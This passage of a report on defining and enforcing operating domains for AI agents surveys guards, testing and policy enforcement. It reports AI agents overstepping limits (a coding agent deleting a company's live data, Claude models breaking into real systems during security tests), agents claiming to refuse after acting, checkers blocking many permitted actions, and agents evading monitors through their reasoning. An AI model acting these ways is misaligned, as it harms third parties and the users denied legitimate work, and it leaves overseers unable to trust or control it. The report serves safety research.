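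Stating the limits helps a great deal. Yang and colleagues added a line to each request. For most tasks, this line named the environment, owner and software component the agent could touch. Each line in effect defined a small operating domain for one task. All three agents then repeated the 128 tasks, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 runs.

This result would be harder to reproduce with a general-purpose agent. The researchers derived the lines from the answer key, while a user would have to think of the limits in advance. Eight lines were enough because the tasks came in only four kinds, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. An agent that accepts any task would need new lines for each new kind. Software could try to write them from the user's request, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that translating ordinary language into formal conditions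 introduces errors of its own.

Clear limits also work less well when they keep the agent from reaching its goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) consists of 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by going outside the user's limits. Depending on the model, agents went outside those limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs.

### What an agent can reach

A list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. An agent allowed to run code can do whatever that code can do with the files, passwords and network connections on the machine. Even without an email tool, it could write a short program that sends email. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent with one tool that reads private files and another that posts to a public website could publish the files. An agent that uses one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences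 of tool use.

Owners do not always know what access they have granted an agent. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete much of the live data of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web addresses. The token could also delete stored data, and PocketOS said its hosting provider had not warned it of this. Even a careful list of the agent's powers would probably have been wrong, because PocketOS would have written that the token could only change web addresses.

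Strangers also supply part of an agent's input, whereas a metro's protection system takes its readings from equipment the railway installed. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose agents similar to OpenClaw and found that several of their protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. The researchers think established techniques from operating system security could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some capabilities "remain insecure by design".

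An owner could require the agent to read only trustworthy text, but this would rule out most of the web. An attacker can also look for the combination of circumstances that the agent handles worst, so rare conditions come up more often than they would if they arose only by accident, as wheel slip does on a metro.

An agent's actions can also have effects it never sees. A change to some code may automatically trigger its release to customers, while the agent sees only a message that the change succeeded. A metro control centre can usually see where every train is, but an agent often works on systems that belong to someone else. *ScopeBench* describes security agents that run mostly on clients' live systems, where a mistake harms the client. If a condition concerns the state of such a system, the agent may be unable to check it.

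### Telling whether a task is inside

Unfamiliar text is an unreliable sign that a task is outside a general-purpose agent's domain. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats recognising such tasks as a problem of detecting requests unlike those the agent is meant to handle. But "Delete the old branches" is an ordinary request for a coding agent, and it is outside the domain if the branches belong to another team. A request in an unusual dialect may also be well inside the domain. Bensalem and colleagues likewise distinguish unfamiliar input from an environment outside the domain.

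*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the problem. The researchers turned each model into 21 agents, each with a single job, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each agent's instructions listed what it should and should not answer. The researchers then asked factual questions from unrelated subjects, both plainly and rewritten to look like part of the agent's job. The table shows the English-language results. The last row averages the twelve models in the main comparison, all of which anyone can download.

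| Model | Accepted proper requests | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Twelve open-weight models | 88% | 70% | 26% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But if a model misses 1% of disguised requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One miss can also make others more likely. After a human resources agent built on Llama 3.3 answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions dropped from 99.6% to 53%.

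No request is off-topic for a general-purpose agent, so a check has to look at what the agent is about to do and whether it has permission. Yang and colleagues tried to improve such checks without adding rules. Using stronger checking models from the same companies did not reduce the number of unpermitted actions missed for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses on the same 24 actions fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

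The other change was to give the checkers more facts, such as who owned each file. This helped only when the researchers also stated the rules that made those facts relevant. Without the rules, checkers across nine models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with the basic information and 59% with the extra facts. Once the rules were stated, the miss rate fell to 9% with the basic information and 1% with the extra facts.

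### Knowing how an agent behaves

Even inside an agreed domain, an owner needs to know what the agent will do, and small changes in the wording of an instruction can make a large difference. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how clearly they identify its target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The tools, the surroundings and the correct action stay the same across all versions of a task.

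The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. They acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was vague. Signs that a mistake would have serious consequences barely made them less likely to act. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

An agent's behavior also depends on the software around the model. Qu and colleagues found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on which product it ran in. The safest product was OpenHands, which asks before continuing. A test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how the finished agent will behave. Similarly, a motor controller that worked well on an ordinary train proved unsafe in the Yokohama design.

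There is also no agreed way to describe where an agent works well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, compare three agents whose makers all said that they generalise. One moved objects in various indoor spaces, another did so indoors and outdoors, and the third worked on travel, information and shopping websites. Zhang and colleagues propose placing such claims in a shared hierarchy, for example "web, travel, ticket booking". They also suggest what a guarantee might look like, such as completing bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without help. This would be useful to a buyer, but it doesn't cover what the agent does on the remaining sites.

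### Counting the combinations

Suppose that an owner describes an agent's work with twelve attributes, each with four possible values. One attribute might be who wrote the text the agent is reading: the user, a colleague, a known company or a stranger. Another might be how easily someone could undo the action. The number of combinations is

4¹² = 16,777,216

At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about 32 years.

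Software testers often reduce this work by covering pairs of values instead. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, and each pair can take 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which gives

66 × 16 = 1,056

pairs of values. A single test sets all twelve attributes, so it covers 66 of these pairs at once. The owner needs at least 16 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

These tests will find a failure that always happens when two particular values occur together, such as text from a stranger and access to passwords. They also remain practical as the list grows. A thirteenth attribute would quadruple the number of combinations to about 67 million but raise the number of pairs only to 1,248.

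Pair testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three values combine. There are 14,080 triples of values, and 30 tests can cover at most 6,600 of them. The PocketOS deletion seems to have been a failure of this kind. Ji and colleagues report that the agent was working on a task meant for a test copy of the system, and Qu and colleagues mention that the backup was on the same storage volume as the live data. The token also had unexpected powers, so at least three conditions contributed to the damage. If any one of them had been absent, the damage would probably have been milder.

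An agent may also respond differently to the same test on different days. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 runs of each test without a failure, the same number as for the obstacle detector on an open line. Thirty tests would take 8,970 runs, or about six days at one minute per run. This is practical, but a failure rate just under 1% would be far too high for many irreversible actions.

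All these figures depend on the twelve attributes being the right ones. Neither pair testing nor the full 16.8 million tests would reveal a danger that depends on something missing from the list. Railways face the same growth in combinations on open lines, but a particular route rules many of them out, whereas a general-purpose agent has no fixed route to limit them.

### Khlaaf's case for one application at a time

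*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that assessors should not try to cover every possible use at once. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, and it was republished as a preprint in 2026. It covers general AI models and predates most of today's agents, but its argument applies to agents at least as strongly.

The likelihood and severity of a hazard depend on where people use the system. Most AI audits examine a model's general properties without specifying a use. If no use is specified, a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that its risk is "intractable" to evaluate. Khlaaf therefore calls for assessing each intended use separately. Even when two applications share a hazard, its causes and consequences may differ.

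In aviation, for example, regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no standard way to approve a generic vehicle for every use. Railways similarly require a specific safety case for each line.

The aircraft comparison is imperfect because the harm an agent can do depends much more on the purpose of its task. An airliner's limits on weight, speed and altitude are the same whatever its passengers plan to do when they land. Assessors may therefore find it harder to define an operating domain for a type of agent than for a type of aircraft.

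To organise the assessment, Khlaaf adapts the operating domain from automated driving and divides it into five categories.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Health, law, finance, transport |
| Users and agents | The people who use, build or oversee the system, or whom it affects | End users, data labellers, people whose data it uses |
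| Vector | The part of the system or its interfaces that a hazard involves | Training data, source code, sensors |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Data, money, equipment |

Assessors pick an application, work through the other categories and consider the hazards that could arise when they interact. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier was trained on too few images of darker skin and misses cancers in patients with darker skin. The assessors then rate the hazard, propose ways to reduce it and rate it again.

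The categories make a good checklist for finding hazards, but they can't be used to test whether an agent is inside its operating domain. "Race" and "data" are topics for an assessor to consider, not conditions that hold at one moment and fail the next. "Health" comes closer, since a program might judge whether a request is medical. But the list of applications also includes "productivity and education", which would cover much of what people ask a general-purpose agent to do.

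The checklist could still lead to a test. An owner who found the hazard in the skin cancer classifier might restrict it to the range of skin tones in its training data, which software could check in each photograph. IEC 62267 also starts from a list of hazards, which the designers of each metro line turn into screens, detectors and rules. Someone would have to do the same work for every application of an agent. The number of cases grows quickly here too, because Khlaaf's lists of applications, protected characteristics and assets alone give 17 × 19 × 7 = 2,261 combinations.

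### The case for breadth

People buy a general-purpose agent because it can do many kinds of task, so they tend to use it outside any listed domain. Someone who gets one to write code may soon have it answer email and book travel. Rules written for coding would give little protection there, but the model's own judgement would still apply. On this view, developers can do most for safety by training models to behave well everywhere, including in situations nobody has described. For example, a model that recognised that a colleague's files were not the user's to delete would not need a rule about ownership.

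Many researchers seem to take at least part of this view for granted. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 49 gave the agent no rules. The designers of those 49 expected the agent to follow common sense. Zhang and colleagues treat breadth as a goal and connect it with trust, since people rely more readily on an agent that also works in unfamiliar settings. But they also want developers to state the boundaries of that breadth, so their position is compatible with operating domains.

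Better models help. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in a customer-service benchmark, the share of runs that broke a safety or security rule fell from 52% to 20%. But they object that a company needs to rule certain actions out, which a lower average does not do. Khlaaf notes that a system that does exactly what its users intend can still harm other people, so aligning it with users' wishes does not remove the need to look for hazards.

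Hong and colleagues see enforced rules and good models as complements. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules for three agents with narrow jobs. For example, code can stop an airline agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed. Other rules need judgement, such as one against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Yang and colleagues' results also support combining rules with good models. Writing down the rules reduced errors for every checking model they tried, but the models still differed, and one continued to block 38% of permitted actions.

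Bensalem and colleagues reach a similar position from theory. An agent's owner can check a plan against the user's wishes before the agent observes its environment, but can check the state of that environment only afterwards. They conclude that no single safeguard can perform both checks.

The evidence for combining rules with good models comes mostly from agents whose work was already limited. Hong and colleagues found five benchmarks with checkable rules that applied across tasks, all for domain-specific agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents in their review had such rules. They think many companies could use domain-specific agents safely, but that general-purpose agents are still too risky for those companies. Enforceable rules for a general-purpose agent would probably have to concern things that change little from task to task, such as which accounts it can use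 and which files it can alter.

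## How can an agent's operating domain be specified and enforced?

The owner of a general-purpose agent can list what the agent is able to do, even though nobody can list every situation it may meet. An agent without a payment tool cannot send money, even if text on a web page instructs it to. If the agent has a payment tool, the owner can add a guard, a component separate from the model that checks each proposed action against fixed rules. A guard that blocks payments above €1,000 will do so even in situations that nobody foresaw, because it does not have to recognise the situation.

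The braking calculation in train protection assumes that the driving software will fail badly. The equivalent assumption for an agent would be that an attacker completely controls the model. The owner would then have to work out the worst the agent could do with its tools and permissions.

Agents are harder to limit than trains because their actions have no common scale of danger. A slower train is nearly always safer, but a payment of €100 to a fraudster can be worse than one of €10,000 to a landlord. Rules for agents therefore have to cover who an action affects and why it is taken, as well as its size.

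### The domain and the autonomy envelope

Bensalem and colleagues divide an agent's operating domain into five dimensions. The last column of the table extends their scheme to software-only agents.

| Dimension | What it covers for a robot | Possible equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles, movement | Machines, files and networks within reach |
| Perceptual | Working sensors, visibility | Whether the records it reads are complete and up to date |
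| Contextual | Time of day, people present, closed rooms | Office hours, systems under maintenance |
| Governance | Authorisations, areas with special policies | Accounts and permissions |
| Social or normative | Privacy, restricted roles | Confidentiality, duties to clients |

The first three dimensions come from automated driving. Bensalem and colleagues added the other two because an agent is sometimes capable of actions it isn't permitted to take. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor safely at an hour when the hospital forbids it.

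While the agent is inside its domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets how much freedom it has. It consists of three things:

- L, the level of autonomy, such as acting alone or asking first;
- Π, the actions and tools the agent may use;
- H, the longest it may run before a checkpoint.

The envelope depends on current conditions. In the robot example, a badly lit corridor is still inside the domain, but the robot has to go through it more slowly.

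The limit H resembles a train's movement authority. Metro equipment can extend the authority automatically, but an agent's checkpoint will often need a person, because no instrument can confirm that the next hour of work is safe.

### Do software agents need three layers?

Because Bensalem and colleagues think that no single safeguard is enough, they propose three layers:

- The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the agent starts.
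- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the domain, and sets the autonomy envelope.
- The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

Each layer relies on the one before it. The operational layer assumes that someone has authorised the plan, and the functional layer assumes that the robot is inside its domain. When layers set different limits on the same thing, the strictest limit applies.

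The argument for three layers is that different checks have to happen at different times. A check made before the robot starts cannot cover the state of its surroundings, and a check made only after it has observed them may come too late to stop an unauthorised plan. Nobody can check the robot's movements until it moves. If one component combined the domain check with the control of movement, the controller would have no settled result from the domain check to rely on.

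Bensalem and colleagues want the robot's plan checked in advance, partly because physical actions are usually irreversible. Some software actions, such as making a payment or leaking a document, are just as hard to reverse, but a programmer can undo a change to code if the old version still exists. For reversible work in a test copy, a check afterwards may be enough.

The functional layer is also less distinct in software. A robot keeps moving between decisions, whereas a software agent usually acts through separate tool calls. A guard that runs just before each call can examine the user's request, the current records and the proposed action together. The remaining difficulty is mostly with effects that add up across calls, such as the agent's total spending, and the same guard can track these totals.

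The user layer also cannot always determine in advance what the user wants. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a request to refund the person who sent money last week. The agent has to read the transaction history before anyone can tell which payment would be right.

Bensalem and colleagues anticipate the objection that one component could do everything. They reply that it would have to work in stages, so it would still be three layers, but with hidden boundaries that are harder to audit. This reply makes their claim difficult to disprove, since any single guard that worked would count as three layers. In practice, software agents should probably have one check when the task arrives, to set its limits, and another before every action, to compare the action with the current state.

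### What a guard can measure

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold that nobody understands learned software well enough to guarantee its behaviour, so they want simpler components around it to provide the safety. This approach depends largely on whether those components can work without AI.

One of their examples is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays. Engineers know how to assure both systems. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must locate pedestrians, which usually requires AI. If the guard relies on the car's own perception, it will also miss any pedestrian the car misses.

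Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. The simplest one they consider assurable adds a conventional backup with its own source of information. Such a backup tends to be crude and may, for example, brake hard for a cardboard box. A better arrangement puts a second AI system, dedicated only to safety, between the main system and the backup. Nobody can guarantee what this middle system will do, but it makes emergency interventions rarer. Nuclear power stations have a similar sequence of a control system, a system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown.

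Language models often have safeguards trained into them. These safeguards rely on the model's interpretation of the situation, so they may fail whenever that interpretation is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such safeguards help but see no way to guarantee the benefit, and they want developers to provide ways to connect external guards.

Software agents have an advantage here. The amount and destination of a payment are exact values in the tool call, and a guard can look up the supplier in a database without a camera or a model. The guard has more trouble checking facts that no database holds, such as whether the goods were of acceptable quality.

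The owner can also redesign the job to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a driverless shuttle bus on its own track so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. A company could similarly ask suppliers for electronic invoices with fixed fields, instead of letting an agent interpret scanned letters.

### Several small domains

A guard that has to work everywhere will often intervene when it shouldn't. Bloomfield and Rushby propose "micro-ODDs", small operating domains that each have a specialised guard. In heavy traffic, a car's guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might look further ahead with cameras and adjust the speed. A detector works out which domain the car is in and selects the guard. The detector needs assurance too, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to make that possible.

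This could let a general-purpose agent keep some of its breadth. The same model might write code under one set of permissions and pay invoices under another. Having a model choose the set by interpreting the request would be risky, since the tests of off-topic requests showed that disguised wording can easily mislead a model. Choosing by an exact fact, such as which account the user has signed in to, would be safer. Outside all the small domains, the agent could have read-only access to public information.

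Each small domain would still need its own hazard analysis. Tasks that cross domains could bring back dangerous combinations of tools.

### How many rules can ordinary code enforce?

Hong and colleagues tested how much of an agent's policy simple guards could enforce. They took the written policies for an airline agent and an in-car assistant, and had a language model generate one for a medical records agent. They thought code could enforce 93 of the rules (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple methods. About two-thirds needed only a check of the tool call against existing records, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

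They then wrote guards for most of these rules and ran the agents with and without them. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are now old, so the comparison matters more than the scores. Although every agent had the full policy in its instructions, agents without guards broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, with the highest rate on tasks designed to provoke violations. The guards prevented all of these violations by design.

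The less predictable result was that the agents completed as many tasks as before, or more.

| Agent | Model | Success without guards | Success with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The two airline differences could be due to chance, since that test had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation gives the agent an opportunity to correct itself instead of finishing with the wrong result.

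These agents had narrow jobs and few tools, so the result may not carry over to an agent with an open-ended job.

### Rules that depend on what has already happened

Some actions are safe only after others. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guard that keeps a history and checks each tool call against it. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The guard allows a call only if:

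- at least one permit covers it;
- it meets every requirement that applies;
- no prohibition applies;
- every check ran without an error.

The last condition makes the guard fail-safe, because missing information blocks the action. Requirements can refer to earlier steps, so an agent may have to read an order before changing it. The guard takes its facts from the company's database and ignores claims in the text the agent reads, so a planted note that the customer has already agreed has no effect. A real confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once.

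Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard's decisions always match the logical meaning of its rules. They also tested it on customer-service tasks with five fairly small models. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when it didn't explain them.

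A second test shows that limits that don't fit the job can also block legitimate work. When agents under attack had read-only permission, the success rate of attacks made directly in the request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks involved changing something. In telecoms, where few tasks involved changes, success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

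### Writing the rules for each request

It is difficult to write a fixed rule about payments for a general-purpose agent, because a payment that one request calls for could be theft under another. Tiffany and colleagues built a system at Google in which a language model writes new rules for every request. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and may pay only Acme and only an amount on the list. Ordinary software then enforces these rules on every tool call.

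Hong and colleagues objected to rules of this kind because a model that writes them can make mistakes and most users could not write their own. Tiffany and colleagues answer that their rule-writing model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker's web page cannot influence it. They also consider writing rules easier than carrying out a long task.

They tested the rules by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent and looking for any permitted way to reach the attacker's goal. The rules ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on a set of short tasks, depending on the model, and 62% to 85% on longer ones. On the longer tasks, this was about twice as many as a simple list of allowed tools ruled out. With the rules, the agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks.

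These security figures assume that the rule-writing model writes rules that match each request, so they do not measure how often it misreads one. In one case it wrote a rule requiring "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury", which blocked a legitimate booking. A rule that was too loose would be harder to notice, because nothing would stop working. Vague requests also lead to loose rules.

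In the tests for longer tasks, the rules also banned a tool that could run any Python program and limited the command line to listed commands. Sankar and colleagues' guard blocked general command-line tools because it could not determine what they would do. Both results suggest that exact limits are practical for a broad agent only if its owner first removes or restricts its most general tools.

### What a proof covers

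Longer sets of rules are harder to check by eye. Sankar and colleagues needed 583 lines of Lean for 45 rules. Several recent systems use software to find mistakes in the rules before an agent runs.

In *Tether* (2026), the owner states something that must never happen, such as secret data reaching the agent. A language model then tries to prove that the rules prevent it over any number of steps, or to find a sequence of steps that breaks them. Lean checks the proof, so the owner does not have to trust the model that wrote it. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules and a logic solver looks for gaps and conflicts between them.

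Other systems start from existing documents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates instructions, tool descriptions and policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. On medical records tasks, the translated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that take microseconds and need no model while the agent is working. It also warns that a guard without judgement will enforce any defects in the policy "exactly as written".

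A proof can show that a guard follows its rules, or that the rules prevent a stated outcome, but not that the rules match what the company intended. A railway safety case has the same limitation.

Sankar and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the guard receives accurate records and that every action with consequences passes through it. Railway engineers would call these assumptions application conditions. If an employee gave the agent a second password that let it bypass the guard, the proof would still be correct, but the agent could act outside its domain.

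### An example: paying supplier invoices

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to pay for goods it has received. The table sets out a possible operating domain, with illustrative figures. "Exact" means that a guard can check the limit from records, a clock or a count. "Judgement" means that a person or a model has to interpret something. "Staff" marks an application condition for the company's employees.

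| Part of the domain | Limit | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Invoices in the accounts inbox that quote an open purchase order | Exact |
| Inputs | The invoice describes the goods on that order | Judgement |
| Inputs | Warehouse staff record a delivery only after counting the goods | Staff |
| Tools | Read invoices, orders, deliveries and supplier records; request a payment; ask finance staff a question | Exact |
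| Amounts | Up to €1,000 alone; up to €5,000 if staff approve that exact payment; nothing higher | Exact |
| Amounts | No more than the unpaid value of goods delivered on the order | Exact |
| Amounts | No more than €20,000 a day in total | Exact |
| Counterparties | Approved suppliers only, at the bank account in their record | Exact |
| Counterparties | Staff confirm new or changed bank details by calling a number already on file | Staff |
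| Hours | Monday to Friday, 09:00 to 16:00 | Exact |
| Hours | Someone in finance is available to answer questions | Staff |
| Checkpoints | Pause after ten payments until staff release the next batch | Exact |
| Checkpoints | Staff compare the ten payments with the invoices before releasing the batch | Staff |
| Checkpoints | Refer an invoice to staff if anything about it looks unusual | Judgement |

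In Bensalem and colleagues' terms, the approval thresholds set the level of autonomy, the tools row sets the permitted actions, and the ten-payment limit sets how long the agent can run before a checkpoint.

Suppose that an invoice for €900 arrives on an order worth €3,000. The warehouse has recorded deliveries worth €2,000, and the company has already paid €1,400. The most the agent can pay is

€2,000 − €1,400 = €600

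The guard therefore blocks the payment, although it is under €1,000. If the guard reports the reason, the agent can ask staff whether someone forgot to record a delivery. The agent should not pay €600 instead, because that would leave the invoice partly paid and might confuse both companies.

The daily limit is harder to enforce if the agent can start several payments at once. If it has already paid €19,500 and requests payments of €400 and €300, each would fit within the limit alone, but together they would bring the total to €20,200. The guard therefore has to reserve €400 for the first payment before contacting the bank. Sankar and colleagues' guard makes such reservations and keeps them if it gets no confirmation of whether the action succeeded. If the bank's reply got lost, that would stop the agent from paying the same invoice again.

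The table also shows the most a hijacked agent could do. It could send ten payments of €1,000, €10,000 in total, before the first checkpoint without approval for any single payment. If staff released every batch without checking it, the agent could send €20,000 a day. The money could go only to approved suppliers for goods the warehouse had recorded, so the company would mostly be paying real debts, perhaps including some it disputed.

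The danger is much greater if a supplier's record contains a criminal's bank account, because every exact check would pass and the payments would go to the criminal. The phone call to confirm bank details therefore matters more than most software-enforced limits. This danger is also why the agent has no tool for editing supplier records.

Some limits may be known only to the people who do the job now. An experienced clerk might know that one supplier bills only at the end of the month, and would question an invoice that came earlier. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such implicit constraints from documented ones, and notes that someone has to draw the implicit ones out of staff before an AI system can use them. In one of its case studies, auditors working with a model found inconsistencies in their own written criteria. The wholesaler's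 first table would probably need changes too.

### Where enforcement is weakest

Limits that depend on meaning are difficult to enforce. Hong and colleagues found that code could not check rules about tone, rules against making things up, some rules about following a procedure, or rules that need common sense. A company can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check. For example, code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but a customer who asked for "something for the delay" would get nothing.

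An agent can also cause harm through what it writes. Sankar and colleagues' guard checks tool calls, so it cannot stop bad advice in a reply. In customer service and travel, attacks that acted only through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it. The invoice agent avoids much of this problem because it can write only to finance staff, although it could still mislead them into approving a payment.

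A series of permitted steps can add up to something the owner would have forbidden. A €4,500 invoice needs approval, but five invoices of €900 do not. The wholesaler could require approval once payments to one supplier pass €1,000 in a week, but a dishonest supplier might then spread its invoices over several weeks. To stop this, someone has to decide which total to limit and over what period. The guard's records must also cover every copy of the agent. Otherwise, two copies with a daily limit of €20,000 each could spend €40,000.

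Proofs about sequences of actions rule out only the outcomes that somebody thought to exclude. Tiffany and colleagues also point out that a hijacked agent could leak information through the timing or order of permitted actions. A guard that checks actions one by one would allow all of them.

Where exact rules are not enough, the only remaining option is often to use another model as the guard. This can help, but that model may misread the evidence or follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. Sankar and colleagues used a model to check their finished runs for policy violations. They audited the 88 runs it had flagged with the explaining guard in place and found that some of its judgements ignored reliable records. For instance, it wrongly flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad.

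A guard that uses a different model is only partly independent. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their training data and would examine the same plan. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no practical way to show that two such systems fail independently.

Tiffany and colleagues limit the damage by letting a model add restrictions but never remove them. The wholesaler could do the same with its judgement rows. The model could hold a suspicious invoice for staff but could never raise the €1,000 limit. If the model missed a forged invoice, the exact limits would still apply, so the wholesaler should set them at a loss it could bear.

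## What should an agent do when it leaves its domain?

A guard can refuse an action that breaks a limit, but the refusal may leave a task half done. An agent can also leave its domain without attempting a forbidden action. Either the agent or the software around it has to notice that the domain's conditions no longer hold, bring the work to a safe state and hand it to a person who can resolve the problem. A metro train does most of this by braking, but agents have no single action that is safe in nearly every situation.

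### Noticing the exit

A detector of unfamiliar input is as unreliable during a task as at the start, because unfamiliar input can be inside the domain and familiar input can be outside it.

The wholesaler's invoice agent could face both kinds of mismatch. An approved supplier might send its first invoice in Finnish, which is unusual but within every limit. Or an ordinary invoice might arrive after the company's record of past payments has stopped updating. The agent is then outside its domain, because the guard can't check whether someone has already paid the invoice. A check on the age of the newest payment record would catch this, but a detector of unusual text would not.

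Asking the model provides only weak evidence, even though it has read everything relevant. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A supervisor who read only the final message would think nothing had happened.

### The 2026 test incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on missed exits. It examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompts did not list which systems were in scope. They told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet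 connected.

"No internet access" was in effect an application condition that nobody had verified. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the problem to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. It adds that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped. Ordinary software can make this check without relying on the model's judgement.

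The models had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Researchers showed the tool outputs from Claude Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because the copies were asked directly, while the original model didn't address the question in its reasoning for 27% of actions. But for the other 72%, it described the outputs as part of the simulation.

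Anthropic concludes that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. In July it had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays from that point, the model acted against the target about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was long established barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Permission was the limit that mattered here, so a better test of whether the target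 was real would not have helped.

Instructions also became less effective as the work went on, whereas a guard applies the same limit at every step. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest item in the model's context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

A model that monitors an agent can also be misled by the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. A monitor should therefore probably judge an agent's actions and their results before it sees the agent's explanation.

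Newer models did better in simulated versions of the tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the surroundings were simulated.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the exit command did not work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also went on to break into an outside system. In replays of a different incident, researchers gave the model a working exit command and said there was no penalty for using it. The model stopped every time within four turns of losing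 its target.

### Stopping halfway through a batch

Suppose the invoice agent is working through ten payments when the payment record stops updating. Six payments have gone through. The agent has sent the seventh but has not heard back from the bank, and it has not started the last three. The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | No further payments leave | Nobody finds out whether the seventh went through, and staff may pay it again |
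| Undo the completed payments | Recovers money sent by mistake | The six were probably correct, and the suppliers may refuse to return the money |
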